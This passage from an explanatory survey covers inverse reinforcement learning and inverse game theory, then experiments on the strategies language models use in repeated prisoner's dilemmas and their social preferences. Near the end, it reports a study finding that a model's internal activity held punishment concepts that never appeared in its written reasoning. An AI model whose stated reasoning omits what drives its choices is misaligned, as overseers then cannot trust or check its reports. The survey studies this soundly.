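The observer can learn nothing else about the four rewards from the policy. The money payoffs from the first section (12, 7, 4 and 0) satisfy both conditions, but so do the utilities of an altruist who values the partner's payoff up to half as much as their own. Setting all four rewards to zero also satisfies them, and would fit any other behaviour too, because a player who gains nothing from any action can't do better by acting differently.

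Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a policy optimal and proposed choosing the rewards that most clearly separate the observed policy from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but not necessarily the true one. In the example, suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 12, and the observer chooses them to maximise the observed action's total advantage over the other action across the two states. The observer then assigns 12 to mutual cooperation and 0 to everything else, although the player earned 7 for mutual cooperation and could have earned 12 by defecting.

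### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

A player's best policy doesn't change if the observer multiplies every reward by the same positive number or adds the same constant to all of them. It also survives a less obvious change called potential shaping. The observer gives each state a number Φ and replaces each reward with

reward + δ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over time the additions cancel out, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state. In the example, let Φ be 6 while the computer cooperates and 0 once it punishes:

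| | Cooperate with a cooperating computer | Defect on a cooperating computer | Cooperate with a punishing computer | Defect on a punishing computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money payoffs | 7 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| After shaping | 6.4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

A player with the money payoffs gives up an immediate gain of 5 to protect future earnings. A player with the shaped payoffs prefers cooperating to exploiting and would cooperate even in a single round. Over the whole supergame, both gain 22 by cooperating, so they behave the same way.

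Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a player's rewards an observer can't detect. If the player always chooses optimally, the observer can't rule out any reward that makes the same actions optimal in every state. If the player makes logit choices with a known precision, the only undetectable changes are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Noisy choices therefore reveal more about rewards than optimal ones, because players make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward.

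Moving reward between results matters when the observer wants to predict behaviour in a new environment. Suppose a gamble with even odds is worth 5 to a player. The two prizes could be worth 10 and 0, or 6 and 4, so the observer can't tell what the gamble would be worth at other odds. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on the result of an action, the learned reward may be completely wrong wherever the new environment gives the results different probabilities.

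Many researchers now use maximum-entropy methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. These methods assume that a sequence of actions becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises, much as in the logit rule. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that many different sets of rewards can still explain the same noisy choices. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, the observer can pick any long-run value for each state, and exactly one set of rewards will then fit. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. In the example, there are four rewards and two log-odds.

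A second environment can close this gap. Cao and colleagues prove that two players' policies determine the reward up to a constant if the players share the same reward but have different discount factors, or if their actions have sufficiently different consequences. (The precise condition is that a set of linear equations linking the two players' long-run values has only trivial solutions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.) In the example, the log-odds of cooperating with a cooperating computer depend on

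(R − T) + [δ/(1 − δ)] · (R − P)

plus a correction that an observer who knows λ can calculate from how often the player chooses each action. With the money payoffs, the expression equals −5 + 3 = −2 when δ is 0.5 and −5 + 27 = 22 when δ is 0.9. An observer who measured both could solve for the −5 and the 3.

A known last round can also make it possible to work out payoffs from play. Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment is enough if the number of rounds is finite, the reward is the same in every round, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the player's actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths through the states. In the example, the player's choice in the last round depends only on R − T, and the observer can then infer from earlier choices how much the player values the future. The experiments that announced the last round relied on this logic.

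Both solutions work because the computer plays grim trigger whatever δ is. Human partners would also change their strategies when δ changed, as Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments show, so the observer would have to know those changes too.

### Goals or mistakes

These results assume that the observer knows how the player turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that converts any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Here are three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour:

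| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for the others |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for the others |

Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can also account for whatever the person does there. No matter what someone does on the person's behalf, they can't rule out a reward under which their loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

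When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any planner and reward that fit a policy are enough to reconstruct it, so they can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations in the table add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward also adds very little code, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

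Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the extreme ones, because it would have to include the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All of these results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

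An observer can still infer payoffs by adding assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Assuming the logit rule with a positive λ excludes the planner that seeks the lowest reward. Requiring utility to depend only on what each player receives, as the Fehr-Schmidt function does, excludes a reward for doing whatever the player did. Other researchers allow specific biases, such as short-sightedness, and estimate them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests people share some of these assumptions.

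So the estimates in earlier sections can still have value, but the theorem shows that they depend on a theory of error. An experimenter can test part of that theory in tasks that affect only the player's own money, where the player's goal is less in doubt.

### Two players with two choices

In a game, a player's best move also depends on what the other player does. Suppose the row player earns these payoffs:

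| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | b |
| Bottom | c | d |

The column player chooses Left with probability q. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the row player randomises only if Top and Bottom earn the same on average:

q·a + (1 − q)·b = q·c + (1 − q)·d

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = (d − b)/(a − c)

The observer can therefore learn about the row player's payoffs from the column player's behaviour. If the observer sees q = 0.75, then d − b is three times a − c. The values of a − c and d − b could be 1 and 3, or 100 and 300. They could also be −1 and −3, in which case the row player would prefer Bottom when the column player goes Left and Top when the column player goes Right. If all four payoffs were equal, any q would be an equilibrium.

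Adding 100 to both a and c makes no difference either, because the row player can't control whether the column player chooses Left. So even an observer who knew a − c and d − b exactly wouldn't know whether the row player hopes for Left or Right.

With logit choices, the row player's own behaviour becomes informative. If p is the probability of Top,

ln[p/(1 − p)] = λ·[q·(a − c) − (1 − q)·(d − b)]

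Suppose an experimenter changes the column player's payoffs so that q is 0.75 in one game and 0.25 in another, and the row player chooses Top 62% of the time in the first and 38% in the second. The log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, which gives λ(a − c) = 1 and λ(d − b) = 1. The observer now knows that the row player wants to match Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and cares equally about both. As before, the choices can't separate the size of the payoff differences from λ.

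A known change in the row player's payoffs can resolve this. In the earlier Nash equilibrium, q was 0.75, so (d − b)/(a − c) = 3. If the experimenter adds a bonus of 1 to a and q falls to 0.6, then (d − b)/(a − c + 1) = 1.5. Only a − c = 1 and d − b = 3 satisfy both equations. This assumes that the bonus raises utility by exactly 1, so everything else that affects utility is measured in units of money.

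### Larger games

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, developed a method for games with any finite number of players and actions. They assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, with unknown weights. The Fehr-Schmidt function fits this form, with the player's own money and the two payoff gaps as features. They measure rationality by regret, which is how much a player would have gained on average by replacing one action with another while everyone else's actions stayed the same.

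If nobody has any regret, play is a correlated equilibrium, which is broader than a Nash equilibrium because players can coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Waugh and colleagues don't require regret to be zero, since real players make mistakes. Because they don't know the true weights, they require predicted behaviour to have no more regret than observed behaviour under every possible set of weights.

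Waugh and colleagues prove that predicted behaviour meets this requirement exactly when its regret for each switch of actions, measured feature by feature, is a weighted average of the observed regrets. This replaces infinitely many conditions with a manageable set of linear ones. Many predictions usually satisfy these conditions, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random one. They prove that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction error, measured by the log of the probability given to what happened.

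The method doesn't require knowing how players settled on an equilibrium. But it is mainly designed to predict behaviour, and good predictions don't require the true payoffs. Predicting play in a new game also requires assuming that players with low regret in the observed game will have low regret in the new one.

Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers introduced the name inverse game theory in 2015. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, explain that they studied how a computer can find payoffs that make an observed equilibrium rational in games with a compact description. They assumed that play is a correlated equilibrium. If e(i, j) is the share of rounds in which the row player chooses i and the column player chooses j, the row player's payoffs G must satisfy

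Σ_j e(i, j) · [G(i, j) − G(i′, j)] ≥ 0

for every pair of actions i and i′. Once the observer knows e, these conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs, so a computer can solve them quickly. The reverse problem, finding a Nash equilibrium of a known game, can be very slow in large games. But a solution doesn't have to be informative, as G = 0 always works. Researchers exclude it by restricting the form of the payoffs or adding other information.

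*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) adds information from several slightly different versions of a game. The observer either knows how payoffs changed between versions, as with the bonus above, or learns what players earned on average. The method makes no assumption about which equilibrium players choose. It finds all the games that fit the observations and calculates how far apart the two most different ones are, which shows whether the data support a precise conclusion.

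Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning covers games that move from state to state, such as repeated price competition. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier methods and shows that they assumed different kinds of behaviour, including cooperation, Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone makes logit choices and correctly expects the others to do so. Two methods could therefore infer different payoffs from the same record of play.

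Goktas and colleagues treat inferring payoffs as a contest. One side chooses payoff parameters to make the observed behaviour look rational, and the other looks for the players' most profitable deviation from it. They prove that a computer can solve this efficiently when regret, the amount players could gain by deviating, is a convex function of the parameters. If the observer sees only samples of play, the method searches for payoffs and an equilibrium that together reproduce the samples on average. It predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method, although this doesn't show that it recovered the traders' true payoffs.

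Even payoffs that fit perfectly may predict badly if a game has several equilibria. When two drivers choose which side of the road to drive on, for example, the payoffs don't determine which side they will choose. In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022) give a condition that guarantees a single quantal response equilibrium. The condition limits how the players' costs can interact, and every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, satisfies it. Different costs can still lead to the same equilibrium, so the condition makes the prediction unique without making the inferred costs unique.

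### Estimating every payoff that fits

Barbara and colleagues estimate the feasible payoff set rather than a single payoff matrix. This set contains all the payoffs under which the observed strategies would be a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Users can then add their own assumptions, such as that the game is symmetric. The researchers count an estimate as accurate if every payoff matrix in the estimated set is close to one in the true set, and vice versa.

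They prove that if players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed amount of data can guarantee an accurate estimate of the payoffs. Suppose the column player always chooses Left. If the row player always chooses Bottom, the observer learns only that c is at least as large as a. But if the row player chooses Top even once in a thousand rounds on average, c must equal a exactly, since a player in equilibrium randomises only between equally good actions. In that second case, there is a 90% chance that the observer will not see Top in the first 100 rounds, and so will be unable to tell the two cases apart.

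The problem becomes solvable if every action that players use has at least some minimum probability. The observer then needs enough data to see each of these actions at least once and to estimate its probability. If the minimum is 5%, for example, 59 rounds give a 95% chance of seeing any particular action that the player uses. The data needed to estimate the probabilities grow with the number of actions and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

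The analysis also covers approximate equilibria, in which players may lose up to a small amount by not choosing their best action. A rare choice of Top no longer proves that a and c are exactly equal, so estimation is possible without a minimum probability. But the smaller the permitted loss, the more data the observer needs. This version is more realistic for experiments, where people often make mistakes, but the observer must choose how large a loss to allow.

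### Recovering payoffs and precision in zero-sum games

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use stronger assumptions to get a single answer. They study two-player zero-sum games with entropy regularisation, so players value some randomness in their own choices as well as their expected payoff. Play then settles at a quantal response equilibrium. Liao and colleagues assume they know λ and that payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features.

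If the players have m and n actions, their log-odds give m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if and only if d of these equations are independent. Otherwise, the method returns a set of possible weights. A game with ten actions each has 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the weights can be unique only if the features describe the payoffs with 18 weights or fewer.

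Here is a small example. The row player wins x from the column player if they play Top and Left, and y if they play Bottom and Right. Otherwise nobody wins anything. Suppose the row player chooses Top 51% of the time and the column player chooses Left 26% of the time. The equations are

0.26·λx − 0.74·λy = ln(0.51/0.49)

0.51·λx − 0.49·λy = −ln(0.26/0.74)

They give λx ≈ 3 and λy ≈ 1. If an experiment has already measured λ to be 1, for example, then x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1.

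Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, extend an earlier version of this work to cases where λ is unknown. To separate λ from the scale of the payoffs, they assume that the square root of the sum of the squared weights is known. They prove that the weights and λ are then unique if and only if d of the equations are independent and at least one player doesn't choose all actions equally often.

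In the example, knowing that √(x² + y²) is about 3.16 gives x = 3, y = 1 and λ = 1. If x and y were equal, both players would choose each action half the time whatever the stakes, and the observer would learn only that x = y.

Virk and colleagues also prove that the errors in both estimates shrink with the square root of the number of observations, as long as no action is too rare. In their simulations, assuming the wrong size for the weights had little effect on the estimated ratios between them. However, a wrong size changes the estimate of λ in proportion. Someone who assumed a size of 6.32 in the example would get x = 6, y = 2 and λ = 0.5. The method therefore recovers the relative weights from behaviour, but the accuracy of its estimate of λ depends on the accuracy of the assumed size.

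Assuming a zero-sum game also rules out many of the motives in this literature. When two people divide a fixed sum, the money is zero-sum, but their utilities are not if either cares about the other. Then one player's choices no longer provide a second set of equations for the other's payoffs.

### Players who are still learning

New players may not have reached an equilibrium. In a 2015 study of auctions for search advertisements, Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos therefore assumed only that bidders learn well enough to have little regret, meaning that no single fixed action would have done much better over the whole period. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* reports that they found all the private values that fit the bids under this assumption.

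The same idea works in a simple game where a player earns an unknown amount v for Top and Left, 1 for Bottom and Right, and nothing otherwise. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in 100 rounds.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 25 | 25 |
| Bottom | 15 | 35 |

The player earned 25v + 35. Against the same moves, always choosing Top would have earned 40v and always choosing Bottom would have earned 60. If the player's total regret is at most 5, v must be between 0.8 and 2.67. If the limit is 10, v must be between 0.6 and 3. The observer doesn't need to know how the player learned, but must decide how much regret to allow, and beginners may have a lot.

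This kind of regret treats the other player's moves as fixed, which is a serious problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 70 each. Against ten cooperative moves, defecting would have earned 120, so each player appears to have a regret of 50. But a partner who plays grim trigger would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. An observer who assumed low regret would conclude that both players value mutual cooperation about as much as exploiting a partner, although they may be selfish and thinking ahead. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to compare whole strategies and know how the partner would have responded to each.

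### When the rule of play is unknown

Observers can also assume the wrong kind of equilibrium without any sign of it in the data. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, give an example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns M minus its cost. If both enter, each earns nothing and still pays its cost. The firms know M and both costs, but the observer sees only who enters. Costs vary from market to market and can be negative, for instance if a firm gains something else by entering.

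In some markets, each firm would profit only if the other stayed out. In one model of these markets, the firms play a Nash equilibrium in which the more profitable one enters. In the other, both firms fear the worst and stay out. Kashaev and Salcedo prove that the two models can produce exactly the same pattern of entry if M takes a different value in each.

For example, if the costs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, cautious firms with M = 0.84 and Nash players with M = 0.36 would each leave 13% of markets with no firm, 25% with two firms and the rest with one.

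Suppose the government offers firm 1 a subsidy of 0.44 for entering alone. The share of markets with no firm would fall from 13% to 8% if the firms play Nash equilibrium, but rise to 14% if they are cautious, because firm 2 would fear firm 1's entry in more markets. A policymaker who wrongly assumed Nash equilibrium would fit the existing data perfectly but predict a fall instead of a rise.

Kashaev and Salcedo also give conditions under which an observer can tell such models apart. Each firm must have an observable characteristic, such as the distance from its existing network, that varies over an unlimited range, affects only that firm's profit, and influences firms' decisions only through profits. The unobserved costs must follow a normal distribution or one with similar properties, and firms must never choose an action that they could rule out by reasoning about each other's incentives.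 The observer can then work out from the data both the payoffs and which model produced the data.

Few markets provide that much variation, but an experimenter can set each player's payoffs directly. In the game with two choices each, the experimenter could add a bonus to one outcome for the row player only. If both players play the mixed Nash equilibrium, only the column player's behaviour should change. If both make logit choices, the row player's behaviour should usually change too. The experimenter can therefore check which rule fits before using it to infer anything about the players' motives.

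## Which strategies do language models follow in repeated games?

Researchers have mostly found that language models cooperate at first and stop once their partner defects, much as tit-for-tat and grim trigger do. A few models defect almost every time. The result also depends on the prompt that describes the game. In some models, changing only the prompt's layout turns cooperation into defection.

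### Early results

Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner (2026), as summarised by Anwar and Georgalos, used strategy frequency estimation to compare people with Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error how much each move earns in each situation. Both groups' cooperation depended on the continuation probability δ and the reward for cooperating, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperating was risky. Algorithms that kept the same partner rarely used grim trigger. They sustained cooperation with win-stay-lose-shift and with a strategy that people hardly ever use, which switches moves after both good and bad rounds.

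In a 2023 version of the paper, two copies of GPT-3.5 played each other. They mostly used cooperative strategies such as Always Cooperate and tit-for-tat, and their cooperation hardly changed with δ or the reward. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, another 2023 model, also ignored δ and tended not to forgive a single defection. (Their paper appeared in 2025, but both models are long out of date.)

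Some later models do respond to δ. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played each other and ten fixed strategies. The table shows how often the two models cooperated.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

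With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5. Gemini stopped cooperating when δ was 0.25, as a selfish player should, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. Each tournament ran only once, and successful strategies multiplied as it went on, so the models didn't face the same opponents in each column.

### GPT-5.2 against people

Anwar and Georgalos ran their experiment between March and June 2026, using a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Each of the 234 people played seven supergames with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and δ = 0.8. The model had no memory of earlier supergames.

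People who couldn't chat with the model cooperated in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with one chat before each supergame and 85% with a chat before every round. People who chatted before every round with another person cooperated in 76% of rounds. The gap between 85% and 76% is only marginally significant, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. The two groups also played in laboratories at different universities and had different amounts of time to chat.

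The table shows the estimated strategy shares in percent. (T2 is the strategy that punishes for two rounds.)

| | People, no chat | People, one chat | People, chat every round | People, human partner, chat every round | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 23 |
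| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 47 | 64 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 | 8 | 43 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| T2 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Tremble ε | 17 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only rounds after a defection can distinguish the cooperative strategies. These made up 47% of rounds without chat, 29% with a human partner, and only 16% with either kind of chat with the model. The estimates are therefore least reliable where people cooperated most. For example, the 40% share of Always Cooperate has a standard error of 12 points, and its difference from the 15% share against a human partner is not quite statistically significant, though the difference in tit-for-tat is clearer.

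Tit-for-tat is the most common estimated strategy for GPT-5.2 in every treatment. The evidence is strongest without chat, where people defected often. The model cooperated in almost every first round there, and when cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. The model then usually kept defecting until the supergame ended. Tit-for-tat does the same against a partner who never returns to cooperation, and 40% of these people seem to have used Always Defect, so the continued defection doesn't show that the model followed a less forgiving strategy.

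The 43% share of grim trigger with one chat is harder to explain. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the model's changing shares to the different histories it faced. The model's own messages may also have mattered. It announced permanent punishment in 17% of its messages with one chat, but in only 2% with a chat before every round. The messages remain in the text the model reads before it moves, so announcing a rule could lead it to follow that rule.

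### One model is not a group of players

A 90% share of tit-for-tat means something different for a model than for people. All copies of GPT-5.2 were the same model and started each supergame afresh, so the share can't mean that nine in ten copies had a lasting habit the others lacked. The model may have followed different rules on different occasions, or a single rule that doesn't exactly match any candidate strategy.

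Copies of a model that receive the same text have the same probability of each move and differ only by chance. More runs therefore give a more precise estimate of those probabilities, but no information about other models or prompts. Suppose cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across equally sensible prompts and 10 points across runs of the same prompt. Thirty runs of one prompt would estimate the average over all such prompts with a standard error of about 20 points, compared with about 4 points for one run of each of 30 prompts.

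A language model's estimated tremble rate partly reflects its temperature, a setting that the researcher chose. The model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, and temperature controls how random the draw is. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising λ in the logit rule. If a model that answers with a single word makes the less likely move 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 4% of the time at 0.7 and less than 0.1% at 0.3. When a model writes out its reasoning first, temperature also changes the reasoning, so the effect on the move is harder to predict.

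However, models have a great advantage as subjects because an experimenter can show them any history. To tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger, the experimenter can describe a partner who defected once and then went back to cooperating. A five-round game has 341 possible histories of both players' moves. Recording 30 answers after each would take about 10,000 queries and would measure the whole strategy without a list of candidate strategies. But the invented histories would include moves that the model would rarely make itself, and it might respond to them unusually.

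### How much the prompt matters

Even a complete measurement of a model's strategy would hold only for one prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a strategic player who wants to maximise their own payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran 30 ten-round games for each condition at a temperature of 0.3.

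When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperated, so it earned 3 points in each round it cooperated and 5 in each round it defected. It earned an average of 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. Its earnings with the bulleted list imply that it defected in about 27% of rounds. An observer could therefore have classified the same model as Always Defect or Always Cooperate, depending on the layout of its instructions.

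The gap between the list and the paragraph was much larger when two copies played each other (76 points instead of 27), perhaps because each copy's defections provoked more defections from the other.

Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing how the prompt displayed past moves usually shifted it by less than 10 points. Anwar and Georgalos used one fixed set of instructions, so their estimates for GPT-5.2 may not hold with different instructions.

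### Comparing models by how they respond

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in April 2026 or earlier, all at a temperature of 1. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, for some of the models across prisoner's dilemmas and similar games.

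| | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | below 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | |

Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger. But both strategies defect right after a partner defects, so the low figures in the second column fit either. GPT-4.1 forgave defections even less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Affonso groups it with the Claude models. The strategies differ in how they treat a partner who defected earlier but has just cooperated, and the first column combines those rounds with rounds that follow unbroken cooperation. The Gemini models' figures in the first column are also lower partly because these models always defected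 in the last round.

Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates aren't fully comparable, because the nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, once per game and opponent, while the others also played each other. A model's overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. For example, over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates ten times with Always Cooperate but only once with Always Defect.

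Cooperation also varied widely between versions of a company's models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Because versions differ this much, results for models from early 2026 are a poor guide to how models released later in the year will play.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also took the model's own last move into account, which makes it easier to tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger. The table shows how often each of the three models in a 2025 tournament cooperated after each outcome. In each outcome, the model's own move comes first. The last two rows are for comparison.

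| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Semi-grim | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

None of the three models resembled tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after DC. Gemini was close to the memory-one version of grim trigger. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated about equally often after CD and DC, as semi-grim does, but at twice semi-grim's rate. Each average comes from one model rather than many different people, but it combines rounds with different opponents and histories, so the models may have been reacting to more than the last round.

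### Training a classifier to recognise strategies

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) simulated players who used Always Cooperate, Always Defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, with error rates of 0% or 5%. They trained several kinds of classifier, including neural networks, to identify a player's strategy from a record of play. They then applied the best one to ten-round games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. The inferred strategies varied with the model and the language, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the model.

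For these four strategies, a classifier can't do better than the likelihood formula used in strategy frequency estimation. If the error rate is known and the strategies are equally common, choosing the strategy with the highest likelihood gives the fewest mistakes. A classifier is more useful for strategies whose likelihood is hard to write down.

Huynh and colleagues planned to set aside uncertain classifications, since these might reveal strategies that weren't on the list. But a missing strategy can also produce a confident mistake. Suppose grim trigger isn't on the list, and a grim-trigger player's partner defects in round three of ten and cooperates in every other round. The player cooperates three times and then defects seven times. Win-stay-lose-shift would make the same moves, because it keeps earning the highest payoff after it switches to defection. With 5% errors and equal shares,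 the likelihood formula gives win-stay-lose-shift a probability above 99.9%.

The paper also describes Option A as defection in the text, although Option A is cooperation in the payoff table. If the analysis followed the text while the models played by the table, the results for Always Cooperate and Always Defect would be swapped.

### Do written reasons match the moves?

Language models can write down their reasoning before each move, which may reveal what they expect and how far ahead they look. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify about 3,200 of the nearly 32,000 short explanations from their tournaments. About three quarters of the classified explanations discussed the opponent's behaviour. The chance of the game ending came up more often in Gemini's explanations than in GPT-4o mini's.

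Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning helped to determine the moves, but the evidence is mixed. When the game had a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 63% of moves whose explanation mentioned that chance and in 82% of the others. With a 10% chance, the rates were 87% and 85%. The gap at 25% could mean that considering the end of the game led Gemini to defect, or that it mentioned the end to justify defecting. GPT-4o mini sometimes noted that the game had a 75% chance of ending and then cooperated anyway to build trust. This explanation matches the move, but building trust is a bad reason to cooperate when the game will probably end soon.

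Affonso compared the wording of 41,520 pieces of text from the 25 models and nine fixed strategies. The models' texts formed one cluster and the fixed strategies' texts formed another. Texts from Anthropic's models resembled each other, but otherwise the company behind a model made little difference. The method compares vocabulary, not moves, so a model whose text resembled tit-for-tat's wouldn't necessarily play tit-for-tat.

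GPT-5.2's chat messages are easier to check against its moves because they often state a rule. When players could chat before every round, it announced tit-for-tat 436 times, and its next move fitted the rule 89% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos also report that players carried out only half of their threats to punish after a partner had defected. They present this as a finding about the human participants, but at least 94 of the 108 threats counted came from GPT-5.2, because people made only 14 threats in that whole treatment. Some of the threats that were not carried out may not have been empty, since a message sent after a defection can forgive it and warn against the next one.

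Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which played 250 games against five fixed strategies. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence, asked it which strategy the opponent was using and which move to make, and recorded the probability of each answer. The answers never entered the game, so the questions couldn't affect how the model played.

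The model's answer about the opponent's strategy usually settled before its choice of move. The answer typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against Always Defect and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, while the move settled only at the very end. More reasoning didn't always help. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperating was best, the average probability of cooperating fell from 71% before the reasoning to 35% after it. In 95% of the rounds where the model's final answer misidentified tit-for-tat, it had given the right answer earlier in the same reasoning.

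They also translated the model's internal activity into the words it was closest to producing. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared there but never in the written reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning leaves out some of what the model represents. However, they checked the 20 closest words at every point in a long text, so a word could easily appear without influencing the move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube suggest removing such concepts from the model's internal activity to see whether its decisions change.

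## What social preferences do language models' choices imply?

Researchers have fitted utility functions like those in earlier sections to language models' choices, with conflicting results. One study found that most models dislike inequality more than people do, another found strong guilt and almost no envy, and a third found almost no concern about inequality. Much of the conflict comes from the tasks and functions the researchers chose, though the models differ too.

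### Dividing a sum of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) play a version of the dictator game. The model offered another player a share of a pot. If the other player refused, the model kept everything, so a selfish model should offer nothing. Gemma 3 always offered nothing. Most of the others usually offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference.

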